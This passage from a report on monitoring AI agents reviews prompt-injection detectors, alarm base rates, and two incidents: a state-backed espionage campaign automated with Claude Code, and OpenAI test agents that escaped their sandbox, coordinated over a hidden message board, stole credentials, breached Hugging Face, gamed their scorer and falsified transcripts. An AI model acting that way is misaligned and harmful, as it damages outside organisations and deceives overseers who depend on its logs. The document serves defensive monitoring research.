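This is a serious fault in a system that terminates agents whenever a rule fires, but in a gate, an early match leads only to an unnecessary audit. Zhang and colleagues report that the alarms in their two simulations came at the harmful action, but do not report whether the same was true in the OpenAgentSafety runs.

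### Agent-Sentry: a trained classifier as the first stage

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use a trained classifier to decide most cases and leave the language model only the difficult ones. Their system targets prompt injection. It learns from past benign and attacked runs, and checks each action that has outside effects in up to three steps:

1. Boosted trees examine the order of the tool calls and the origin of each argument, such as the user's request or an email from a stranger. They allow the action, block it or leave it undecided.
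2. For an undecided action, the system checks sensitive arguments against values from earlier benign runs. It allows the action if the values are familiar and their sources can be verified.
3. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request.

The origin of a value matters because the same value can be harmless in one run and part of an attack in another. In one set of tasks, some users ask the agent to email Lily. In other runs, the instruction to email her comes from an injection, and the user only wanted to delete a calendar event. A list of approved addresses would either let the attack through or block the legitimate messages. Agent-Sentry sends the injected email to the language model, which blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

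In a test with 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks, the system allowed 96.4% of the benign runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. The language model made only 3.1% of the decisions, which reduced the average delay from 2.4 to 0.07 seconds per run.

The language model alone, with a tuned prompt, allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, so the cheaper arrangement lost little accuracy. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed only 82.0% of benign runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks. Tuning the prompt therefore affected accuracy more than using three stages instead of one.

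Agent-Sentry was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Trained on its own benchmark and tested on the original tasks from two others, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it wrongly blocked 35.6% of benign runs. Many of those tasks ask the agent to take important details from a file, as in "read payments.txt and pay the bill". A legitimate account number then comes from an untrusted source, just as an attacker's would.

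The abstract gives better figures for these two benchmarks, with 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but they are for a version that uses handwritten checks instead of the boosted trees. The researchers tested that version on the same runs they had used to fit its rules. On separate test runs, it allowed 87.1% of benign runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

These results don't show that Agent-Sentry is better than the system by Zhang and colleagues, which also has to detect careless agents and malicious users.

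### Misses against false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples of answers, code and reasoning, half of which contained misbehaviour. Models that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation was only moderate (−0.54), and some models did better than others on both measures, so an operator may be able to reduce both kinds of error by choosing a better model.

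Changing the prompt often reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When GPT-4o-mini had to quote evidence for its verdicts, its recall rose from 64% to 75%, but its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on their validation set, where tuning raised recall from 31.7% to 78.0% and doubled the false-positive rate. On their test set, tuning improved both.

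Training a monitor on known failures can also make it worse at detecting other kinds. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 14.8% to 0.3%. But its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in how a task was scored rose from 43.3% to 89.9%. The optimiser in the two-stage audit also learned from known failures. Its test tasks were new but came from the same benchmark, so the results don't show how the tuned system would handle a different kind of harm.

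## Two real intrusions by AI agents and the records that exposed them

In a real intrusion, someone has to notice that something is wrong, usually from one organisation's records, and then find out who holds the rest of the evidence, whereas benchmark researchers already know which runs are malicious.

In 2025, a group of spies directed AI agents running on Anthropic's models in attacks on about 30 organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to.

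### GTG-1002: what the model provider saw

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first suspicious activity to mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

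The operators told the model that they worked for a security company and were running a defensive test. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak, the activity involved thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later.) The company gives no threshold and does not identify the classifier or account record that first flagged the activity. Volume alone seems an unlikely trigger, since a busy software company could send as many requests.

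The inquiry took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, so the first alert probably covered only part of the campaign.

Each victim could see only what happened on its own systems, such as scans, logins and file transfers. Anthropic could see the operators' instructions and tell that the same group was attacking several organisations, because all the requests passed through its models.

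However, the provider's records did not reliably show whether an attack had worked. Anthropic's full report says Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and presented public information as a discovery. An investigator with only the model's output would have overestimated the damage and would have needed the victims' logs to correct the error.

The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic responded by notifying the affected organisations, updating its detection systems to recognise patterns of AI-driven misuse, adding new classifiers and starting to develop tools for earlier detection. Outsiders cannot tell how much these changes helped without error rates from before and after.

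### The missing indicators

Some security researchers objected, fairly, that Anthropic's report contained too few indicators for others to check the account or search their own logs for the same group. Companies that Anthropic had not contacted learned of the campaign but not how to look for it, and only Anthropic holds the records behind the claim of 80–90% automation.

The National CIO Review notes that Anthropic shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. This partly answers the practical complaint, but not the one about verification. A drawback of publishing indicators is that it shows the attackers which of their servers and accounts investigators have found. Because the group used few distinctive tools, server addresses and account names would probably have helped more than file hashes.

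### A timeline of the Hugging Face intrusion

The second case began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

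The agents used a shared store of software packages to leave messages for one another and, later, to reach the internet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes an arbitrary file to the package store, the first known case | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
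| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a port sweep | Responders investigate and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage of the store | OpenAI takes the store offline and rebuilds it |
| 7–8 July | Cyber evaluations resume; agents regain internet access and start a new message board | None reported |
| 11 July | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's production machines, then run commands on them | None by OpenAI |
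| 13 July | The last recovered attacker action takes place | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A third alert concerns unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
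| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | – |

The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the start. OpenAI's first alert came 68 days after the first stray file, but that file did no known harm. It is more useful to count from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI's next reported alert came eleven and a half days after that.

### Alerts that did not stop the test

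On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a port scan across several machines), and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

They correctly traced the scan to the hacking test but misclassified it as benign, because agents in such a test are expected to probe for weaknesses. The test authorised the agents to attack an assigned target, but not the systems around it.

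The second alert led to a stronger response. Responders found an administrator-level break-in to the package store, including an unauthorised account. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board or its significance. By then, the evidence was divided within the company, as one team had seen the board in May and the responders had seen it in June.

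Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to separate security alerts from ordinary noise, and that a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. It does not identify the signals or explain how the system weighed them.

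About 58 hours, mostly over a weekend, passed between the first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's machines and the last recovered action. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that some alerts may have waited until staff returned to work.

Hugging Face then reconstructed the attack and published the details on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage that puts the total at about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions by combining its own platform logs with logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used.

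According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents carried out 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, on 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's machines. The outside logs mattered because Hugging Face's own logs probably held little of this preparation.

Hugging Face used language models for much of the reconstruction and says this cut days of work to hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The two-stage audit could treat such refusals as alarms, but they don't help an investigator reconstruct an attack.

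On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model powered the agents. It considered either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Its published account did not mention the possibility that an AI company's own test was responsible.

### The match on 20 July

OpenAI's third alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, where a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

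Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence, and these two matches further supported the conclusion.

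| Who held the records | What they contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' reasoning and tool calls, the message board, internal security alerts | Anyone looking for an attack on Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | Platform logs, security alerts, logs recovered from the outside sandbox | Which model was acting, who ran it and why |
| Organization 1 | An account holding the agents' files and stolen credentials | Where the files came from and what they were for |

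The server name, the credentials and the account were ordinary indicators. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had not published its indicators by 20 July. OpenAI would have recognised the server name, even though it would have meant little to most readers. If Hugging Face had extracted it by 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, the two companies might have found the connection three days earlier by comparing indicators privately.

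OpenAI could also have found the connection on its own, because its agents had discussed Hugging Face at length in their transcripts. OpenAI does not report searching the transcripts when it read the disclosure, and on 17 July it asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data. A search for Hugging Face would have returned many innocent results, since AI researchers use it every day, but limiting the search to the dates of the attack and to transcripts that mentioned credentials would have narrowed the results considerably.

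OpenAI took longer still to find every copy of the model. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

### What the agents' own records added

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

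The researchers worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The board held 1.2 million entries because the agents had split many files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the researchers could follow an idea from one agent to the next.

In a single transcript, an agent might appear to try an unauthorised shortcut and then give up. Read alongside the message board, the same run could turn out to be part of a project involving hundreds of agents. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator, and nine of 30 randomly chosen runs contained work traceable to its assignments.

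The joined records also explained the agents' motive better. Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already knew how to produce the required answer, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it.

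A company that expected agents to steal solutions would watch its answer files and might miss an agent collecting information about the scoring software.

The agents' motive did not change the harm to Hugging Face, because they had used other people's credentials and downloaded private code. Wijk and colleagues also found from the agents' reasoning that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway, which removes much of the doubt about whether they had permission.

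From the unusually detailed records, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved, although such tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898). Agents that could spend longer reasoning were also more likely to take part. An operator could therefore watch more closely, before any harm occurs, when an agent works for a long time on a task that may be impossible, though neither sign is evidence of wrongdoing by itself.

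### How far to trust these records

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In these transcripts, the recorded tool call or its result did not match what had happened. In one case, a command that should have printed one word returned another. All the examples they found were small, obvious experiments. The falsifications were meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the researchers saw no sign that they were meant to fool people.

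The true number is probably higher, because the language model that searched for falsified calls missed at least one known case. More careful falsification would also have been harder to find.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding, stating that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors ultimately receive. The companies' investigators may have meant different logs, or OpenAI may have used a narrower definition of manipulation. In either case, a separate log of operating-system events could reveal the mismatch if the agent did not also control that log.

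The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the server hosting it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents deleted or changed much, but could not rule it out.

To check for gaps in the transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and contained slightly more than 90% of that activity. Some agents also communicated through other services, which the copy of the board did not include.

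The volume of transcripts was a more serious limit. Many ran to millions of tokens, and the researchers had six days on site, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credit. It sometimes missed large amounts of data or invented differences between datasets. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make deceptive behaviour sound reasonable. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but expect that other errors remain.

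The review covered only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the explanation of why its early alerts failed comes from OpenAI alone.

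However, Hugging Face's logs and the message board provide some independent agreement, since they came from different companies and activity in both peaked on 11 July.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of internal coding agents and long-running sessions, but paid less attention to research work such as training and evaluation. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation for its most advanced models, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools.

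The monitors examine the agent's available reasoning, its tool use and the order of its actions. For example, an agent that reads a shared folder, copies a string of characters from it and logs in to an outside website may be using a stolen password. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round security controls.

OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert:

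- The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.
- The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
- If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and is adding decoys that no legitimate task should touch and sensors on its machines.

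OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual alert came eight days after the breach. But OpenAI had also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and decided to let the test run. The new rule on pausing may therefore matter more than the faster alert, because staff must now pause unless they have a good reason to continue.

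The claim about earlier detection also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its reviewing methods while studying this incident, so they should be good at recognising it. The same applies to the results for Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model checks risky tool calls. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

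OpenAI does not publish a false-positive rate for either result, which is important for hacking tests because harmless agents also scan ports and try passwords. A monitor that flagged every run with this activity would have caught the attack on Hugging Face but made the tests impossible to carry out.

The monitor can read the agents' reasoning, so it could have seen their plainly worded plans to cheat. But the agents' prose might also sway its verdict, as it may have swayed Anthropic's classifier.

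### Longer delays and cases nobody found

In another incident, OpenAI did not learn until August 2026 that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed in June. Hugging Face found its intrusion within days because its own systems raised an alarm.

Such comparisons include only cases that someone eventually found. For GTG-1002, even the delay is unknown, because Anthropic has not said when the campaign began. The known cases were also conspicuous. GTG-1002 sent requests at a rate no human team could match, while OpenAI's agents caused an outage and left 22 unauthorised administrator accounts for responders to remove. An agent that copied one confidential file and stopped would have left much less for the same detectors to find.

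Incident reports also leave out the alerts that didn't lead to an intrusion. Hugging Face mentions the "daily noise" that its language model filters, but not how many alerts staff received in the same week or how many were false. The system's success is evidence that it can catch a large intrusion, but gives little information about the work needed to run it.

After the incident, OpenAI looked for missed cases by running a new detector over records of millions of past training and testing runs. It found that agents had communicated through improvised channels during training, and that the more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, had become more common as training went on. A review like this can find only the kinds of behaviour its designers thought to look for, in runs whose records the company kept.

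## Why most alarms can be false even when a detector tests well

Malicious runs are probably much rarer in a company's daily work than in the tests described so far, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Stefan Axelsson analysed this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and the same calculation applies to AI agents.

### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical network with a few dozen computers and about two dozen users. The network could record a million log entries a day, and Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries. A detector that judges the entries in groups of ten would therefore classify 100,000 groups a day, only two of them malicious.

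Suppose the detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one benign event in 100,000. It raises two true alarms and about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If its recall drops to 70%, about 58% are correct. But if it wrongly flags one benign event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are correct even with perfect recall. The share of correct alarms therefore depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall.

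Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to meeting it.

He assumed his base rate. He also had little evidence about how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he relied on studies of people who supervised power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

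### From test scores to daily alarms

Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Among *N* runs, *N* × *p* are malicious and the detector flags *N* × *p* × *r* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *p*) runs are benign, and it flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *p* × *r* / [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

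Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 100 of those runs are malicious, an assumed base rate of 0.1%. The table shows how three of the detectors described earlier would perform on these runs if they did as well as in testing.

| Detector and test | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting on ANT | 85.0% | 1.1% | 85 | about 1,100 | 7% |
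| Boosted trees on RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 93 | about 7,100 | 1.3% |
| Tuned two-stage audit on OpenAgentSafety | 72.8% | 5.9% | 73 | about 5,900 | 1.2% |

The table does not rank the detectors, because the tests used different tasks, different attacks and different definitions of "malicious".

In its own test, Deep Fingerprinting raised 17 true alarms and two false ones, a precision of 89%. The table uses the same recall and false-positive rate, but precision there is 7% because malicious runs are about 100 times rarer than in the test. Precision would fall below 1% with ten malicious runs a day instead of 100, and rise to about 45% with 1,000.

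The number of false alarms is also uncertain. Two errors in 189 benign runs are consistent with an underlying false-positive rate from about 0.1% to 3.8%, or roughly 130 to 3,800 false alarms a day.

An alarm with 7% precision is still informative, because the flagged run is about 70 times as likely to be malicious as a run picked at random. Among the runs that Deep Fingerprinting does not flag, only about one in 6,600 is malicious, mostly because the base rate is low. The detector would still miss 15 malicious runs a day.

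For at least half of all alarms to be true, false alarms can't outnumber true ones. A detector with 85% recall catches 85 of the 100 malicious runs, so it can raise at most 85 false alarms among the 99,900 benign runs. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.085%, less than a twelfth of Deep Fingerprinting's measured rate.

Only a large test can show that a detector meets this standard. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, researchers would need about 3,500 independent benign runs to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 0.085%. The ANT test had 189 benign runs and the test of the two-stage audit had 68, so neither was large enough to show this, however well the detectors performed.

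### How errors accumulate over a run

The calculation above counts whole runs, but many detectors classify single actions and flag a run if any action looks malicious. Suppose such a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign actions and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags none of the 200 actions in a benign run is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so it wrongly flags about 18% of these runs.

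| Actions in a benign run | Chance of a false alarm at 0.1% per action | Chance at 0.01% per action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |

To keep the rate for 200-action runs at 0.085%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one benign action in 235,000.

False alarms probably cluster in practice, for example when an agent keeps retrying a blocked download. If they always came in groups of ten within one run, a rate of 0.1% per action would affect only about 2% of 200-action runs. An operator therefore can't calculate the per-run rate from the per-action rate alone and has to measure it on complete runs.

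Long runs can also improve recall, because a malicious run may contain several harmful actions. If a run has three and the detector has a 50% chance of catching each, it catches at least one in 87.5% of such runs. Requiring two flagged actions before raising an alarm would cut the false alarm rate on 200-action runs from 18% to under 2%. But recall would fall from 87.5% to 50%, ignoring any harmless actions flagged by mistake in the malicious run.

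The base rate also depends on the unit being classified. If every run has 200 actions and each of the 100 malicious runs has three harmful ones, then 300 of 20 million actions are harmful, or 0.0015%. This is close to the 0.002% in Axelsson's example. He noted that his unit of ten log entries was a simplification, and that different kinds of intrusion may need different units.

### What analysts count as a false alarm

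*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Only five agreed that their tools frequently missed attacks, although missed attacks are harder for staff to notice.

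The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. Many distinguished false alarms, where no security event occurred, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected something that the organisation had a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. The practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

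This distinction may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether false positives were a serious problem. It also affects the remedy. Greater accuracy could help stop a detector from mistaking a harmless file transfer for data theft, but it won't help when the detector correctly detects a port scan that the machine's owner has authorised. In that case, the detector needs information about the authorisation. Many alerts about coding agents are probably benign triggers, such as those raised when an agent decrypts browser credentials at its user's request.

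The study collected opinions and did not measure the tools' error rates. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, so the sample may not be typical. But the opinions still matter, because staff who distrust a tool may ignore it. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore forwarded the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off.

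Analysts' time also limits how many attacks a detector can stop. If each of Deep Fingerprinting's roughly 1,140 daily alarms took ten minutes to check, the work would occupy about 24 people on eight-hour shifts. A team with time for only 100 alarms, chosen at random, would find about seven of the 100 malicious runs, even though the detector's recall is 85%. The team could find more by checking the highest-scoring alarms first, if malicious runs tend to score higher than flagged benign runs.

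*Alert Alchemy*, based on interviews with 17 professionals, found that the total number of alerts and false positives also influenced how centres managed their detection rules. A centre that removes a noisy rule saves its analysts time but misses any attacks that only that rule would have caught.

It may be difficult to predict which rules will be noisy. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) compared alerts from two large customers of a commercial security centre with reports of actual incidents. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, technical details such as a rule's detection options did not explain why some rules helped find incidents and others mostly made noise. A company that writes detection rules for its agents may therefore need to run the rules on real activity to learn how many alarms they raise.

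### Requiring agreement between streams

An operator can cut false alarms sharply by requiring both a network detector and a tool-log detector to fire, provided their errors are independent. If each has 85% recall and Deep Fingerprinting's false-positive rate of about 1.1%, together they would flag about 72 malicious runs and 11 benign ones a day. Precision would rise from 7% with one detector to 87% with both.

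But if one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also triggered the second, there would be about 106 false alarms and precision would be about 40%. Benign triggers can easily cause this overlap. For example, an authorised security test looks like an attack in the network traffic, the tool log and the operating-system events, because the agent is carrying out the actions of an attack.

Requiring two detectors to agree also can't raise recall, because the combination misses every attack that either detector misses. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a system that combined Suricata, an open-source program that checks traffic against signature rules, with a random forest. The random forest did well on benchmark data but hardly ever fired on labelled traffic from the researchers' own laboratory network.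 Requiring both to agree therefore discarded most of what Suricata found, and the researchers could not show that the combination was better than Suricata alone.

Their system matched alerts that occurred within 60 seconds of each other. They warn that clock errors, shared network addresses and several people using the network at once can all link unrelated alerts. The laboratory tests were too small to show how often these false links would occur in a company. For AI agents, a shared run identifier would link alerts more reliably than time, if the streams record one.

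### Reviewing alarms in stages

A language model can also act as a second detector that re-examines only the first detector's alarms, so it reads about 1,140 runs a day instead of 100,000.

The second stage of Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code dismissed about 95% of the benign actions that the first stage had flagged and kept about 89% of the overeager ones. If a second stage had the same effect on Deep Fingerprinting's alarms, about 76 true and 50 false alarms would remain each day, a precision of 60%. Adding such a review to the two-stage audit, which has a higher false-positive rate, would leave 65 true and about 280 false alarms, a precision of 19%.

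These figures are only illustrations, because Anthropic's stages classify single actions and the company tuned them for one product. A reviewer also needs evidence that the first detector lacked, such as the user's request or a record of who authorised a port scan.

### Separate thresholds for different roles

Agents with different jobs are likely to have different base rates. Suppose that coding agents make 10,000 of the company's daily runs, 80 of them malicious, and customer-service agents make the other 90,000, 20 of them malicious. For a detector with Deep Fingerprinting's scores, about 39% of alarms about coding agents would be true, compared with under 2% of alarms about customer-service agents.

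The company could raise the threshold for service agents. If this reduced recall for that group to 50% and its false-positive rate to 0.1%, the company would have about 78 true and 195 false alarms a day across both groups. Precision would rise from 7% to 29%, but the company would miss seven more malicious runs a day. The better threshold depends on how much damage a service agent can do. One with access to every customer's records might justify a lower threshold even if most of its alarms are false.

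All the figures for the two roles are invented, and the evidence for this remedy is indirect. TraceAegis did well with a separate profile for each agent, but those agents had fixed workflows, and the result doesn't isolate the benefit of separate profiles. Smaller groups also provide less data. A company would need about 3,000 benign runs from one role, with no false alarms, to be confident that the role's false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. A new kind of agent would have no past runs.

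### Letting a language model investigate

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested whether language models could take over the first part of an analyst's investigation. Their system starts with an alert and a summary of the network log, including the most common warnings and addresses. It then works in four steps:

1. A language model plans the search. It can choose up to four prepared database queries and write one of its own, and it must also choose keywords to look for in the text logs.
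2. Ordinary software checks that the queries are safe and runs them.
3. A second call to the model summarises the evidence.
4. A third call reads only this summary and gives a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". It can also ask for one more round of searching.

The researchers took two 30-minute sets of logs from the same web server, one from an attack that included repeated password guesses and the other from a period without attacks. They invented an alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour" and ran each of four models 100 times on each set. The table shows how often each model gave each verdict.

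| Model | Attack logs: malicious | Attack logs: benign | Attack logs: uncertain | Benign logs: malicious | Benign logs: benign | Benign logs: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 85 | 14 |

Without the search, the models received only the alert and the summary of the network log, and none ever gave a verdict of "malicious". The paper's text states that they all classified the attack as benign, but its results show that two of the four were nearly always uncertain and a third usually was. The extra evidence clearly helped, whichever description is right.

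The models differed most on the benign logs, which matter most for reducing analysts' work. Claude 3 Haiku cleared 89% of the false alarms, while GPT-5-mini cleared none. GPT-5-mini's verdicts separated the two sets of logs perfectly, but it would save staff no investigations if they checked every "uncertain" verdict. Closing alarms automatically is risky because Gemma called the attack benign in 4% of its runs and Qwen did so in 3%.

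However, each model examined the same two sets of logs 100 times, so these percentages mainly measure how consistently it judged one attack and one quiet period, not its error rate across different alerts. The attack was also conspicuous, with 286 failed logins for one user from a single address. The researchers chose the benign logs because no attack was under way, not because they contained legitimate work that resembles an attack. The test therefore gives little information about benign triggers, which the analysts in the 2022 interviews considered the main source of false positives.

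Eilertsen and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it needs testing with more attacks and real alerts. They chose small, cheap models, one from March 2024, so newer models might do better. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, because a hundred investigations with either commercial model cost less than $10. At that rate, checking all 1,140 daily alarms might cost little more than $100.

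### Why laboratory scores fail to transfer

The calculations so far assume that a detector keeps the same recall and false-positive rate outside the laboratory. *SoK: Reshaping Research on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a review of the field, argues that security teams have hardly used the findings of hundreds of papers, partly because researchers misunderstand how detectors work in practice. Some evaluations, for instance, involve no experiment in any network, real or synthetic. The researchers may only train and test a classifier on a published file of network flows.

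The review also points out that security staff examine high-level reports, not every item that a classifier flags, so the number of flagged items can be a poor measure of their workload. If a nightly backup job causes 300 false alarms, a monitoring tool might group them into one report that an analyst can dismiss in a few minutes. But if the tool groups an attack with the backup alarms, the analyst may dismiss the attack too. A study that measures only the classifier would miss both effects.

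Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023) had already described this gap between research and practice in *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*. They reported that practitioners were sceptical of advances in machine learning, and blamed the limited scope of research papers.

Few researchers test whether a detector works on a different network. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reviewed detectors that learn from only a few examples of each attack, and none of the studies it included trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that published results for detectors that represent traffic as a graph were fragile when researchers reran the systems. It also warned that datasets differ in several ways at once, including the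 network, the logging method and the type of attack, so it is hard to tell which difference makes a detector do better on one dataset than on another.

False-positive rates may be especially misleading. Axelsson noticed that when the organisers of a DARPA evaluation introduced unfamiliar attacks, the detectors' recall fell sharply but their false-positive rates did not rise correspondingly. He suspected that the organisers had changed the attacks but not the ordinary traffic, so the detectors never faced unfamiliar benign activity. US export restrictions kept him from getting the data to check. More recently, Agent-Sentry's rate of wrongful blocks rose from 3.6% to 35.6% on unfamiliar tasks.

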